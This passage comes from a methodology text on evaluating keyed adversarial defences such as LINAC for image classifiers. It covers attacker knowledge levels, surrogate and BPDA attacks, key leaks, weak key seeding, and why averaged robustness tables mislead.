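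LINAC's results call for similar caution, because a single adversarially trained network unrelated to LINAC produced stronger attacks than the surrogates that copied it. The learned substitute did better still, so the strongest level 2 attack passes the check, but its advantage comes from combining several attacks. PGD alone left 44.05% accuracy when run through the substitute and 44.06% when run on the unrelated network. With PGD, stolen weights and a full description of the defence thus gave the attacker almost no advantage, so a better attack probably exists.

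Passing the check proves little, since the attacks at both levels may be weak. Carlini and colleagues recommend several further tests:

- Success should not rise when the tester doubles the number of steps.
- It should reach 100% once the budget is large enough. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can then do better than guessing.
- Where a weaker attack fools the system on an image and a stronger one does not, the tester should find out why.

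They also suggest fixing the randomness of a random defence to see whether the attack then works. The equivalent test for a keyed defence is to run the attack with the correct key first. If the attack fails even with the key, its failure without the key is not evidence that the key gives any protection.

Some of these tests are harder to apply to language models. Schwinn and colleagues noted in 2025 that even attacks with no limit on the prompt could not break these models without considerable manual effort, so the failure of such an attack does not by itself show that the test is faulty.

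### Plotting success against knowledge

Level 3 covers estimates of very different quality, so it needs a curve instead of a single number. The horizontal axis should show an error measure that suits the transform, such as the share of wrong positions in a permutation or the relative error in a matrix. Each point should combine results from many estimates with the same error, some with random mistakes and some with structured ones, and the plot should show the spread.

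A seed has no useful scale of this kind, because a nearly correct seed generates an unrelated transform. The tester can instead report how much work it takes to find the missing bits, or vary the size of another kind of leak. For LINAC, an attacker might obtain some transformed images from inside the system and train a substitute to reproduce them. The horizontal axis would then show the number of leaked images.

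A second plot should use the same runs but put gradient alignment on the horizontal axis. The first plot shows how dangerous a leak of a given size would be, and the second helps explain why. If attack success depends closely on alignment, and alignment barely falls as the attacker's error grows, the defence is vulnerable to rough guesses no matter how many keys it has.

Biggio and Roli's evaluation curves add the perturbation budget as a third variable. The tester can draw one line for each budget, then replot the results with the retained share of the attack's effect multiplied by the budget on the horizontal axis. In the linear model, success depends only on this product, so the lines should merge into one. If they stay separate, alignment at the starting image does not determine success for that network, and testers can't rely on the formula to predict results at untested budgets.

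### Several keys

A result for one key may not be typical, because each key produces a different transform and usually requires a newly trained network, and either could be unusually strong or weak. The tester should draw several keys independently, complete the table for each, and publish the lowest, highest and average results. Retraining a network with the same key but different starting weights would show how much of the spread comes from training.

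If a tester finds no weak keys among ten, up to 26% of all possible keys could still be weak, at a 95% confidence level. If the tester finds none among 30, this limit falls to about 10%.

The report should also explain how the defender generates keys. LINAC's key could be any 64-bit number, but the team generated it by seeding a standard random-number generator with 42, a popular choice among programmers. This is harmless in an experiment, but in a deployed system, an attacker who tried keys generated from common seeds might find the right one within a few attempts.

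### The cost of moving up a level

Researchers disagree about whether a robustness claim should take the attacker's computational effort into account. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand steps, and argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Schwinn and colleagues include computational effort in their definition of an attacker's capability because it makes a test more realistic. A report can accommodate both views by listing the computational effort next to each success rate, without excluding attacks that require too much.

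Designers can also misjudge how much computation an attack needs. One defence randomly rescales and pads its input. Its designers dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible, and their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues used an attack that averaged over the random choices, which left 0.0% accuracy.

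The report should say how many queries and how much computation it takes to move from one level to the next, separately from what it takes to attack each image. If identifying the transform takes $C$ queries and each attack takes $q$, the average over $n$ images is $q+C/n$ queries per image. As with ordinary preprocessors, the one-time share $C/n$ soon becomes negligible as $n$ grows. If the tester could not reach the next level, the report should describe the search that failed.

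### After a key leaks

Anyone who obtains a leaked key is at level 4, so the level 4 figure applies until the defender replaces the key. The report should state how the defender would detect a leak, how long replacement takes and what it involves. Drawing a new LINAC seed takes no time, but the classifier must then be retrained, which took 1,000 passes through the training data in the original experiment.

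The tester should also save perturbations made with the old key and try them on the network with the new key. For LINAC, the closest evidence comes from attacks built on networks with other keys, because a retired network would be one of these. Attacks built on any one of these networks left about 82% robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$, so replacing the key should stop most saved attacks of this kind. It would not help against attacks that never depended on the key, such as those built on the unrelated adversarially trained network.

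Replaceable keys also make public testing easier. A defender can publish one network with its key and deploy another with a different key. Outsiders can then test robustness at level 4 without endangering the deployed network. Such checks are rare unless designers make them easy. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

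### The table for LINAC

Rusu and colleagues' figures fill only part of the table below. Each cell gives robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, first for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and then for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Clean accuracy is 93.08%. All attackers have the training data. A dash means the team's main evaluation has no test for that cell.

| Level | Weights | Live queries | Attacks new in this row | Upper bound from all valid attacks |
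|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | No | No | 39.20% / 71.92% | 39.20% / 71.92% |
| 0 and 1 | No | Yes | – | 39.20% / 71.92% |
| 2 | No | No | – | 39.20% / 71.92% |
| 2 | No | Yes | – | 39.20% / 71.92% |
| 2 | Yes | No | 35.32% / 61.23% | 35.32% / 61.23% |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | – | 35.32% / 61.23% |
| 3 | Yes | No | – | 35.32% / 61.23% |
| 4 | Yes | Not needed | – | 35.32% / 61.23% |

Levels 0 and 1 share their rows because an attack from an unrelated network requires no knowledge of the defence. The third row has no result. Rusu and colleagues trained surrogates with wrong keys, but they chose those keys by testing candidates on the real classifier's weights, so their attacks belong in the row for attackers who have the weights. Keys chosen at random might have worked about as well, but that would need a separate test.

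All the figures come from one network and one key, so the table cannot show how much results vary across networks or keys. The bounds in the fifth row may also be too high. Under $\ell_\infty$, the 23 surrogates together left 37.04% and the learned substitute left 35.32%, but these totals don't show how many images survived both. The combined figure could be anywhere from zero to 35.32%, depending on how much the two sets of surviving images overlap. Under $\ell_2$, it must lie between 36.56% and 61.23%. Publishing the result for each image would determine the combined figures without any new attacks.

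The empty cells matter most where the attacker can query the live system, because query attacks defeated block-wise shuffling almost completely. The level 4 row is the easiest to fill because Rusu and colleagues released the code and the trained classifier, and printed the key in an appendix. A tester could use the real transform in the forward pass and the learned substitute in the backward pass, as in BPDA, and try query attacks on a local copy with the correct key.

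### Why a single average misleads

Averaging the table's rows can mislead because the result depends on how the levels are divided into rows. Suppose a keyed classifier has a robust accuracy of 90% at levels 0, 1 and 2, 50% at level 3, and 10% at level 4, while an adversarially trained classifier without a key scores 60% at every level. The keyed classifier has the higher average, 66% against 60%. Splitting level 0 into two rows, with and without queries, would raise its average to 70% without making it any more robust.

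An average is meaningful only if its weights are the probabilities of facing each kind of attacker:

$$\bar R=\sum_r p_r R_r.$$

If a share $p$ of attackers have the key and the rest are at level 2, the keyed classifier's expected accuracy is $90-80p$ per cent. It beats the other classifier only when $p$ is below 37.5 per cent, and a reader can't tell from an equally weighted average of the rows whether $p$ is that low.

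$p$ can also change over time. It may be close to zero before a leak and close to one soon after someone posts the key online. Accuracy would then fall from about 90% to about 10%, and an average of 66% would describe neither situation. Averages over types of attack have a similar problem. Talluri reports a 23.5-percentage-point difference between the average and worst-case robustness of leading CIFAR-10 models across several norms.

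A defender with good records of past attacks and leaks may be able to estimate the probabilities. The weighted average can then help with planning, as long as the defender publishes it with the weights and the individual rows so that readers who expect more leaks can recalculate it.
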